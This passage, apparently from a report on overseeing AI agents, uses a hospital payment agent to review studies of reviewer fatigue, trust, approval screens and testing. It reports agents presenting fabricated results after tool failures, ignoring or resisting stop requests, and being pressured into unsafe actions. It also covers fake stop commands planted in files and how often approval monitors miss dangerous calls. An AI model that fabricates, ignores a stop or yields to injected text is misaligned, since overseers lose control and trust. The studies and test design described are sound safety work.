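Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI but showed no clear change afterwards. The two studies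 used different measures, and 13 doctors is a small group, but the Norwegian result suggests that loss of skill is not inevitable.

### Alert fatigue in a clinic

Medical software has interrupted doctors with warnings for decades. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied whether people ignore alerts because there are too many to process or because each alert loses its effect over time. They analysed 1.27 million reminders, such as those to offer a vaccine, that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York received over three and a half years.

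Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. If that relationship held over a wider range, three more reminders per visit would reduce acceptance to 0.7³, or about a third of its original level. Acceptance also dropped by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of a separate set of alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

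More surprisingly, clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. These results are compatible with the decline in Anthropic's trial, which happened within a session. They suggest that busy reviewers aren't necessarily worse, and that cutting useless and repeated requests may help more than hiring another reviewer.

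The study compared clinicians without changing how many alerts they received, so it can't prove cause and effect. Ignoring an alert may also be the right decision. The result still supports exempting Veltman's new account from the 30-day hold once someone confirms it by phone.

### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the working day. At the hospital, they might look like this:

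| Remedy | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The clerk chooses the matching order before seeing the agent's choice |
| Grouped review | The clerk sees all the changes to one supplier's account together |
| Rotation and breaks | Clerks alternate between approving requests and other work |
| Practice without AI | Each clerk matches some invoices by hand every week |
| Separate roles | Nobody approves a payment that helps them meet their own targets |

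They also recommend planting known errors to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention.

Having the clerk choose first is a sensible defence against automation bias, because the clerk can't copy an answer they haven't seen. But if this takes an extra 30 seconds per request, it would add about 38 minutes a day for 75 requests and more than three hours for 400. It is therefore practical only if the hospital has already reduced the number of requests.

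Mitchell and colleagues propose these remedies but don't test them. They acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. They also warn that measuring reviewers' speed and refusals is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well instead of reviewing well. For example, a clerk who has to refuse 3% of requests might refuse some that should be approved.

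One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and users will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. The Norwegian study gives this objection some support on lost skill, but not on approvals late in a session.

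Better explanations and logs would not fully solve the problem, though Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say they would. Explanations can be wrong or can fix the reviewer's attention on the agent's answer, and no screen will help someone who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. The trial of four approval screens by Hossain and colleagues is encouraging, but its volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of a fuller screen would last through a working day.

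The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that people who use the same system may want conflicting things. They add that training on users' ratings can't replace oversight if tired users prefer confident answers. Their reply is strongest when a request has unstated limits, because even an excellent agent may not know, for example, whose files the user meant.

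### Which approach suits which action

Anthropic wants to replace most routine approvals with an automated check. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues would rather redesign the reviewer's work. Willison prefers to limit in advance which data and tools an agent can reach. His example is a software package with instructions to download files before running its tests. The download looks like an ordinary step but steals the user's data, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent it. An agent without access to valuable data can't leak it, even if nobody recognises the attack.

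These approaches suit different actions, so the hospital can use all of them:

| Action | Main protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up orders | Limits in advance: read-only access to the records the task needs | There is nothing to approve |
| Routine payments under 2,000 euros | Automated check, with a cumulative limit | There are too many for careful review, and the limit caps the loss |
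| Larger payments, new suppliers and changed accounts | A person with time and independent evidence | There are few of them, mistakes are expensive, and a phone call can reveal what no record contains |
| Changes to the live payment system | A person who understands the system | One mistake can affect every payment |
| Raising the agent's own limits | Limits in advance: never allowed | The agent has no legitimate need for it |

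The automated check can be worthwhile for routine payments even if it misses most of the wrong ones. Under the hospital's rules, 340 of the 400 daily payments don't need a clerk. If two of those are wrong, reviewing all 340 by hand would cost 1,700 euros to prevent at most 1,000 euros of damage. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.4% would hold one or two good payments, which would cost about 7 euros to review. Even if it caught only one wrong payment in ten, it would prevent 100 euros of damage a day on average, which should more than cover the cost of running it. But the published error rates come from coding, so the hospital has to measure its own on invoices.

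Human review is more worthwhile for actions that are rare and expensive. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still advises users to review such changes themselves. This advice is consistent with its trial, which measured how people handle a stream of mostly routine prompts. A clerk with six minutes and a supplier's telephone number can check a request more thoroughly.

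Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, already combine the approaches. They block the most dangerous commands and let auto mode judge the rest. One engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them occasionally, but approves each action when Claude comments on other teams' code on the engineer's behalf.

A clerk reviewing payments that an automated classifier also checks may assume a payment is safe because the classifier didn't flag it. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The hospital's harness should therefore show the clerk the classifier's result only after the clerk has decided, and hold the payment if either the clerk or the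 classifier flags it.

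## How oversight affects users' trust

Approval prompts, editable rules and failure reports can all change how much people trust an agent, sometimes in the wrong direction. A clerk who skips a check because a classifier raised no flag trusts the classifier too much.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance, which is a behavior. Reliance can differ even when trust is the same. For example, a clerk may trust the agent equally on a 90-euro invoice and an 18,000-euro one, but check only the larger because more money is at stake. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely, as a language model is.

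Reliance is appropriate when people accept the agent's work if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Lee and See call relying on a system when one shouldn't "misuse", and rejecting what it can do "disuse". Suppose a wary clerk and a trusting clerk each review the same 100 payments, four of which are wrong:

| The agent's proposal | Wary clerk accepts | Wary clerk rejects | Trusting clerk accepts | Trusting clerk rejects |
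|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (96 payments) | 86 | 10 (disuse) | 95 | 1 (disuse) |
| Wrong (4 payments) | 1 (misuse) | 3 | 3 (misuse) | 1 |

The trusting clerk decides 96 payments correctly and the wary one only 89. But if a wrongly rejected payment costs 5 euros for a second review, the wary clerk's mistakes cost 550 euros and the trusting clerk's cost 1,505. The trusting clerk wrongly rejects fewer payments but wrongly approves more, and wrong approvals are far more expensive. The hospital should therefore want its clerks to have calibrated trust, which means trusting the agent when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong.

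### Taking part in the agent's work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people are better at judging an agent when they help it plan and watch each step. The study recruited 248 people online. An assistant built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. Two groups could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, while the other two could not. Within each pair, one group let the agent run automatically, while the other approved each action, gave feedback on it or replaced it. Participants also said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct result.

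Taking part had no significant effect on people's general trust in the agent, and it didn't make their trust better calibrated. The table compares the group that could change nothing with the group that could change both the plan and the actions:

| Task | Expert score of the original plan (of 5) | Trusted the plan, no involvement | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, full involvement |
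|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted the currency plan almost as much as the alarm plan, even though the currency plan put two transactions into one step and the agent always missed one of them. He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they were well organised and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote that the plans "look nice".

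The researchers' measure of trust in plans has a flaw. It counts trust as justified only if experts gave the plan full marks. Trusting the credit-card plan therefore counted as a mistake, although the agent usually carried it out correctly, while trusting the trip plan counted as good judgment, even though the agent nearly always chose an unsuitable itinerary. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing people's trust in the execution with its result. By that measure, people in all four groups judged correctly 64% to 66% of the time, after the researchers excluded plans that participants had made worse.

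Participants made many plans worse by editing them. Editing helped with the currency task, but it lowered the quality of all three plans that had been perfect. When participants only edited the plan, success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75%. Approving and correcting actions helped most with the trip task, where an attentive person could spot the wrong itinerary. Across all six tasks, the groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences could be due to chance.

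Involvement also meant more mental effort and lower confidence. Lower confidence could be an improvement with an agent that fails about half its tasks, but it didn't help people identify the failures. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at judging the results. The hospital should still let a clerk correct a plan when the clerk knows something the agent doesn't, such as a new contract, but it shouldn't treat the clerk's approval as strong evidence that the plan will work.

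### Clearer screens and personal rules

As described earlier, the new screen in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. The published averages imply that the 12 participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with an ordinary log and 11 of 24 with the new screen. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, shows where the rise came from:

| Answers that participants accepted | Ordinary log | New screen |
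|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Wrong answers | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People using the ordinary log were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted, so low confidence could have prompted a second look. This difference disappeared with the new screen. Green check marks may be part of the reason, because the screen showed one whenever the agent classified a requirement as met, even incorrectly. The sample is small and the size of the effect very uncertain, but a hospital that asks clerks how sure they are should first check whether they are less sure when they are wrong.

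Writing their own rules doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three kinds of control among 113 people without professional software backgrounds. One group approved each action, one left the decisions to a model, and one wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for plain-language categories of consequence.

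The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. The agent then took 148 actions beyond what these users had requested. A person had approved 133 of them, the highest approval rate of any group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, but Yan's analysis was exploratory and can't establish the reason. An editor that makes "ask" the easy choice may mainly produce more prompts.

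How often an agent asks may also affect users' trust. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), people reported more trust in agents whose autonomy depended on the risk than in agents with no autonomy. Full autonomy made no significant difference. These results suggest that the hospital's graded table could earn more trust than asking about everything. But the experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that people caught more errors.

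### What experienced users do

Most of these experiments are short, and people may supervise an agent differently after hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, which then asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

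Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from its own staff are consistent with the idea that the agent's performance justified giving it more freedom. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

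The same figures could also have less reassuring explanations. Anthropic later acknowledged that manual review can become habitual, and Mitchell and colleagues would expect people to disengage after approving so many prompts. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the rise in interruptions as slight. Interruptions are also a loose measure of supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing context or corrections, but 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already got enough help.

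Experienced users may also differ from new ones. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably left before using it that much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also says that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit them.

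None of these figures measures trust directly. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions new and experienced users stopped, and that comparison would be the best way to tell watchful users from inattentive ones. Giving up approval prompts may reduce protection only slightly, because testers rarely refused a dangerous command late in a session.

Even the favourable interpretation applies poorly to payments. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it. Interrupting an agent late also helps less, because a payment is harder to reverse than a file edit.

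### Being able to change the result

Editable rules might make people more willing to use an agent even if they don't make them better reviewers. The classic evidence comes from forecasting. People often stop using an algorithm after they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do (algorithm aversion). *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies that paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they did better as a result. They still preferred the modifiable algorithm when they could make only very small changes.

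Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested the same idea with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Before starting, some participants had to choose between using a model's predictions unchanged and ignoring them. Others had the same choice but could shift each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and a third group could change predictions freely. Roughly half the participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day.

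Being able to adjust the model's predictions made people significantly more willing to use it. Seeing how the model worked had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Of the 68 participants who did better than the model, 67 had seen its predictions, so they may have corrected some of its mistakes.

These experiments measured how much people used the algorithm, which is reliance rather than trust. More use was good because the algorithm was usually better than the person, but the same can't be assumed of an agent that has just read a forged letter. People's adjustments had a real but small effect, so the experiments can't show whether a control that does nothing would work as well.

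In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. The researchers led some participants to believe that the system was learning from their feedback, although it never changed. This belief had no significant effect on trust.

People who corrected the system's boxes on photographs trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Correcting the system did not lower trust when the task was to choose which words best showed a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Although accuracy stayed constant in both settings, people thought the photograph system was getting worse and the text system was getting better.

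Matching an invoice to an order is more like drawing the box, because there is usually one right answer. A clerk who spends the day correcting matches sees mostly errors and may come to underrate the agent. The hospital could show the agent's overall record next to the corrections, for example "398 of yesterday's 400 payments needed no change".

A small amount of control can therefore make people use a system more, but merely appearing to give them influence doesn't reliably do so and may backfire. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies of human teams in which people lost trust when a leader asked for their views and then ignored them. This is another reason for the rule editor to warn clerks when a new rule will have no effect and to show them what a working rule catches. None of these experiments followed people who edited an agent's rules over months, so the long-term effect on trust is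 unknown.

### Why people may dislike the better check

People may not enjoy using the controls that protect them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied "cognitive forcing", designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept an AI's recommendation. The earlier remedy, in which the clerk chooses the matching order first, is an example. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explaining the recommendations did, but there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it.

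If the hospital chose its approval screen by asking clerks which they preferred, it might pick the one that lets the most errors through. People do sometimes like extra steps, and 81% of participants in the checkpoint study described earlier preferred intermediate checks. Those checks saved time on tasks that contained an error, so people could see the benefit. But a clerk who has to make an independent choice before approving a payment sees only the delay when the payment is correct.

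People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited most from cognitive forcing. Clerks who find the extra step most tiresome may therefore gain least from it, and a successful trial with two enthusiastic volunteers would be weak evidence that it helps the rest of the office.

### After a failure

Agents will eventually make mistakes that users notice, and most experiments on how this affects trust use robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered materials, first successfully and then with a staged failure. The average trust score rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure. When the robot apologised with a sad face, the score rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, the apology recovered only 38%.

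A large drop in trust is reasonable for someone who has seen one success and one failure. A clerk who can consult a long record should react much less. If 50 of an agent's last 10,000 matches were wrong, one more error raises the estimated error rate only from 0.50% to 0.51%. The recovery in trust after an apology is harder to justify, because an apology isn't evidence that the robot will do better next time.

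Other findings on apologies and explanations are mixed. In earlier experiments reviewed in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), specific explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements, and adding an apology helped further. In the same experiments, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all lose their ability to restore trust as failures accumulate.

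An agent's failure reports should not be judged by how reassuring they are. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a robot navigation study in which blaming outside factors repaired trust better than the other explanations did. At the hospital, "the bank's service was down" might restore more trust than "I misread the account number", whichever was true. The harness should therefore write failure reports, like approval requests, from its own records: what went wrong, which payments it affected, what the harness has done, and what remains unknown.

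Reports of successful recoveries also need careful wording. If the bank's connection drops and the harness completes the payment with its original key, the clerk learns that the retry system works, but not whether the agent reads invoices correctly. Separate records for retries and invoice matching would stop the clerk from trusting the agent's matching more because a payment was recovered, or less because the bank had an outage.

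The robot experiments are a weak guide to how people respond to an agent's failures. People see at once when a robot fails to deliver something, but a wrong payment may be discovered weeks after the agent reported success. The research on agents also relies heavily on people who are new to them. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), for example, knew AI chatbots well, but none had used a comparable general-purpose agent.

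Researchers have begun to record users' behaviour as well as their opinions. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) observes when people hand an operation to an agent and when they do it themselves. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording each transfer of control and occasionally asking users about trust, including after deliberately introduced failures. A similar experiment with payment clerks could give one group honest failure reports and another only reports of success, then compare how many wrong payments each group stops.

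## Testing the scaffolding and measuring it in use

To find out how many errors its safeguards stop, the hospital has to create failures for which it already knows the right outcome. Supplier complaints reveal only the errors that the safeguards missed. The hospital should run these tests before release and, in small numbers, during normal work.

### The order of the tests

The tests that take the least effort should come first, because the faults they find would undermine the results of later tests. For example, the results of a trial with clerks are of little use if the harness is applying a mistyped limit.

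| Test | What the hospital does | What passing means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known cases | Runs past payments, including every known error, through the rules | The harness applies the written rules correctly to these cases, though a rule may still be missing |
| 2. Tool failures | Makes each tool time out, refuse a request, lose a confirmation and return half its data | These failures end in a safe state |
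| 3. Absent reviewers | Leaves requests unanswered at night and close to a deadline | Silence never releases a payment, and somebody hears about invoices that are nearly due |
| 4. Stop commands | Stops the agent at awkward moments | The harness prevents new actions whatever the model does |
| 5. Planted dangers | Gives the agent forged letters, and gives the checks and clerks dangerous requests | The safeguards catch a known share of dangers of this kind |
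| 6. Trial period | Has the agent propose payments while clerks send them | The proposals are good on current invoices, but sending and retrying are still untested |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before running the tests. Otherwise a team eager to launch may decide afterwards that eight out of ten was good enough. The hospital should also repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, a tool or the agent's instructions.

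### Breaking the tools on purpose

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and set up a tool failure in each of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, the agents still reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs. In 6% to 26%, they presented a wrong answer as fact. The kind of failure mattered more than the model:

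| Failure | Right answer | Wrong answer presented as fact | Reported a problem or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum as the total revenue. At the hospital, if the register returned only half the open invoices, the agent could report that it had paid every open invoice. Test 2 therefore has to include failures that produce no error message.

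Kaynar and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a stronger model watched each run for signs of trouble and ordinary code compared the figures in the final answer with the tools' outputs. Right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong answers presented as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version, which only asked the stronger model whether an answer was made up, rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

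A failure test can mislead if the agent never calls the broken tool, because the planned fault then doesn't happen. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* left out 226 of its 1,920 trials for this reason, and a hospital that counted such runs as passes would overrate its agent. The score may also leave out side effects. When Retinraj checked 12 recorded runs for unauthorised and duplicate actions as well as for the requested action, the number of successes fell from ten to eight. The hospital should therefore grade a payment test by the entries in a simulated bank account.

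The faults should resemble real ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its mix of permanent, transient and intermittent faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in public software projects. The hospital can base its faults on its own error logs.

To test a repair, the hospital needs to reproduce the failure it was meant to fix. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records a run, changes one tool response and runs the agent again, first without the repair and then with it. It reuses recorded responses until the agent does something different, then switches to the live tools. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Here too, most failures were silent, with agents confidently using wrong outputs.

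### When nobody answers

To test how the scaffolding handles absent reviewers, the hospital can hold a test payment at 16:00 on a Friday while the finance manager's account is inactive. The request should reach a substitute with the authority to decide it. If the substitute doesn't answer either, the payment should stay on hold and the invoice should appear on Monday's list of urgent cases.

The hospital should also send an approval after the request has expired and create 300 requests at once to see whether urgent ones get lost in the queue. A harness can pass all of these tests even if its reviewers approve everything, so the tests don't measure the quality of review.

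### When someone says stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded agent runs and looked at how each model responded. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for it per task, or 63,000 tests in total. The models could ask the software to verify that a request came from a trusted operator.

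The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models continued even after they had verified the request, often to finish their work. Kimi K3 took a warning about its token budget, which included an order to stop, as a reason to hurry.

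Without the verification step, models had to guess which requests were genuine. Biyani and colleagues tested this on the terminal tasks, and also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read:

| Model | Did not comply with a genuine request | Stopped for a fake one, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 |
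| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 |

If a hospital relied on the model to obey requests to stop, it would have to choose between an agent that may ignore its clerks and one that someone can switch off with a sentence in an invoice. The test also has to check tool calls, because in 77% of the non-compliant responses without verification, the agent neither stopped nor openly refused or postponed the request.

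These results don't show that models try to avoid being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier experiment with thirteen models. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time under one clarified instruction, but only 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

For the hospital, the reason matters less than having a stop that doesn't depend on the model. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) compared asking the model to stop with having the harness end the run, using six models, most of them now old. When asked to stop in the middle of a task, the models did so in 28 of 120 trials (23%). The harness stopped all 120 runs it was meant to stop, and none of the 60 that had received no stop signal. This is unsurprising, because an agent can't act once the harness stops running its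 tool calls, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't show that the models have become more obedient.

The hospital's stop button should block new calls, cancel scheduled retries and halt every copy of the agent, but it can't recall a payment the bank has already received. It is therefore most useful to test the button just after the harness has sent a payment and before the confirmation arrives. The harness should then list that payment as unclear, with its idempotency key, so a clerk can find out what happened.

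### Planted dangers and the trial period

Tests with planted dangers should start with the agent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios, using a language model to put pressure on them over several turns. In one scenario, an agent that handled building permits looked up records showing that a fire inspection was still outstanding, then closed the permit after two more messages about keeping the work moving. Language models judged 47.1% of episodes unsafe. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary work. A hospital can copy the method by sending its agent three increasingly urgent emails from a fake supplier.

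Next, the hospital should test its classifier and clerks with dangerous requests, each paired with a harmless one that looks similar, so that blocking everything doesn't get a perfect score. It should also test the agent's own decisions to stop, pairing cases where stopping is correct with similar ones where going ahead is correct. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), telling GPT-6 Astra that it was allowed to stop raised its rate of correct stops from 23% to 79% but lowered its rate of correctly going ahead from 82% to 67%.

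During the trial, clerks send every payment and the agent only proposes. For a sample of perhaps 30 invoices a day, clerks should decide before they see the agent's proposal. Another person should settle any disagreement, since the clerk may be wrong. Ten working days would give 300 independent comparisons.

### Why average success is not enough

Suppose two agents each process 90% of invoices correctly. One fails on every handwritten invoice and no others, while the other fails at random. The hospital can use the first agent safely by sending handwritten invoices to a clerk, but it can't predict which invoices the second will get wrong. An average also counts a wrong cost code and a payment to a fraudster as one error each.

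Repeating the same task separates the two agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, then

pass^*k* = *q*ᵏ.

Pass^8 is the probability that an agent succeeds on all eight independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it instead always fails on the 10% of tasks that involve handwritten invoices and always succeeds on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

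In practice, *q* is unknown and differs between tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate its pass^*k* as

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and then average over all tasks. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45 = 20%, because only one in five selections of eight attempts leaves out the failure. A single task gives a rough estimate, so the average needs many tasks.

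GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The model must therefore have handled some tasks reliably and others rarely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same measure and separates tasks that an agent always solves from those it solves only sometimes. At the hospital, the tasks in the second group are the ones to send to clerks.

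Small error rates also add up across separate tasks. An agent that gets 99.5% of payments right has only a 13% chance of getting through a day of 400 payments without an error.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the tools' data and made tools fail with 20% probability. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately in customer service and hardly at all on general research tasks. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors.

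Their consistency score for a task is (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Most models tested by Rabanser and colleagues coped well with the tool failures but differed widely in how they handled reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared overall accuracy with and without occasional faults, whereas Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault for every run they counted, and those faults included partial data, which agents handled worst. This difference may explain why the two sets of results on tool failures seem to conflict.

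Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. In customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. That result comes from only 26 tasks, after the researchers excluded 24 with possible benchmark errors, and a language model judged what counted as a violation.

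### One day of the invoice agent

Suppose 10 of the agent's 10,000 daily tool calls are dangerous. Checking every call for 20 seconds would take about 56 hours a day, which is the work of seven full-time clerks. If the clerks caught 13.6% of the dangerous calls, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, about 8.6 of the 10 would still go through.

If 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous, an automated check with a catch rate *r* and a false alarm rate *f* lets through 10 × (1 − *r*) dangerous calls and stops 9,990 × *f* harmless ones. At the published rates of 89% and 0.4%, it lets through about 1.1 dangerous calls and stops about 40 harmless ones. A clerk would then review about 49 stopped calls, about nine of them dangerous. The danger is much easier to take seriously when one in five or six of the calls a clerk reviews is dangerous than when one in a thousand is.

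However, the two rates come from different tests. Anthropic measured the 89% on the dangerous commands it had planted in the testers' sessions, and the 0.4% on its employees' ordinary tool calls. Other test sets give very different results:

| Source of the rates | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous calls let through, of 10 | Harmless calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted commands, ordinary calls | 89% | 0.4% | 1.1 | 40 |
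| Real overreaching actions, ordinary calls | 83% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 |
| Artificial data leaks, ordinary calls | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 40 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 33% | 42% | 6.7 | 4,196 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 92% | 2% | 0.8 | 200 |

With the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous tasks, 8.1 dangerous calls would go through, almost as many as with the inattentive clerks. *Shall We Approve?* compared six existing approval systems and found a similar spread. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks on one benchmark, and in 35.3% to 94.1% on another that hid the harm inside the tools that commands called.

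The number of dangerous calls is also a guess. If there were only one a day, the check would let through one dangerous call every nine days and still stop 40 harmless calls daily. The hospital therefore needs to measure its own rates on invoices before it can use this calculation to choose between designs.

### What to measure in use

Tests before release can't cover everything. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent is designed to be flexible, so nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions in advance. The hospital should keep watching these figures:

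| Measure | Bad trend | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Rises towards 100% | It also rises when the agent improves |
| Review time | Falls to a few seconds, especially late in a shift | A clearer screen also saves time, and a clerk may leave a request open during a break |
| Missed planted errors | The share rises | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real fraud |
| Needless escalations | Clerks approve more of the agent's requests unchanged | A phone call about a new account can be worthwhile even if the account is genuine |
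| Duplicate effects | The bank statement shows more double payments | A bank outage can cause a rise without any change in the agent |
| Recovery time | The hospital takes longer to return to a safe state | The figure looks good if the clock starts only when somebody notices the failure |
| Harm per thousand actions | Losses rise relative to the agent's work | Extra lookups lower it, and a fraud may take weeks to appear |

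A rising approval rate is much stronger evidence of a problem if clerks also miss more planted errors.

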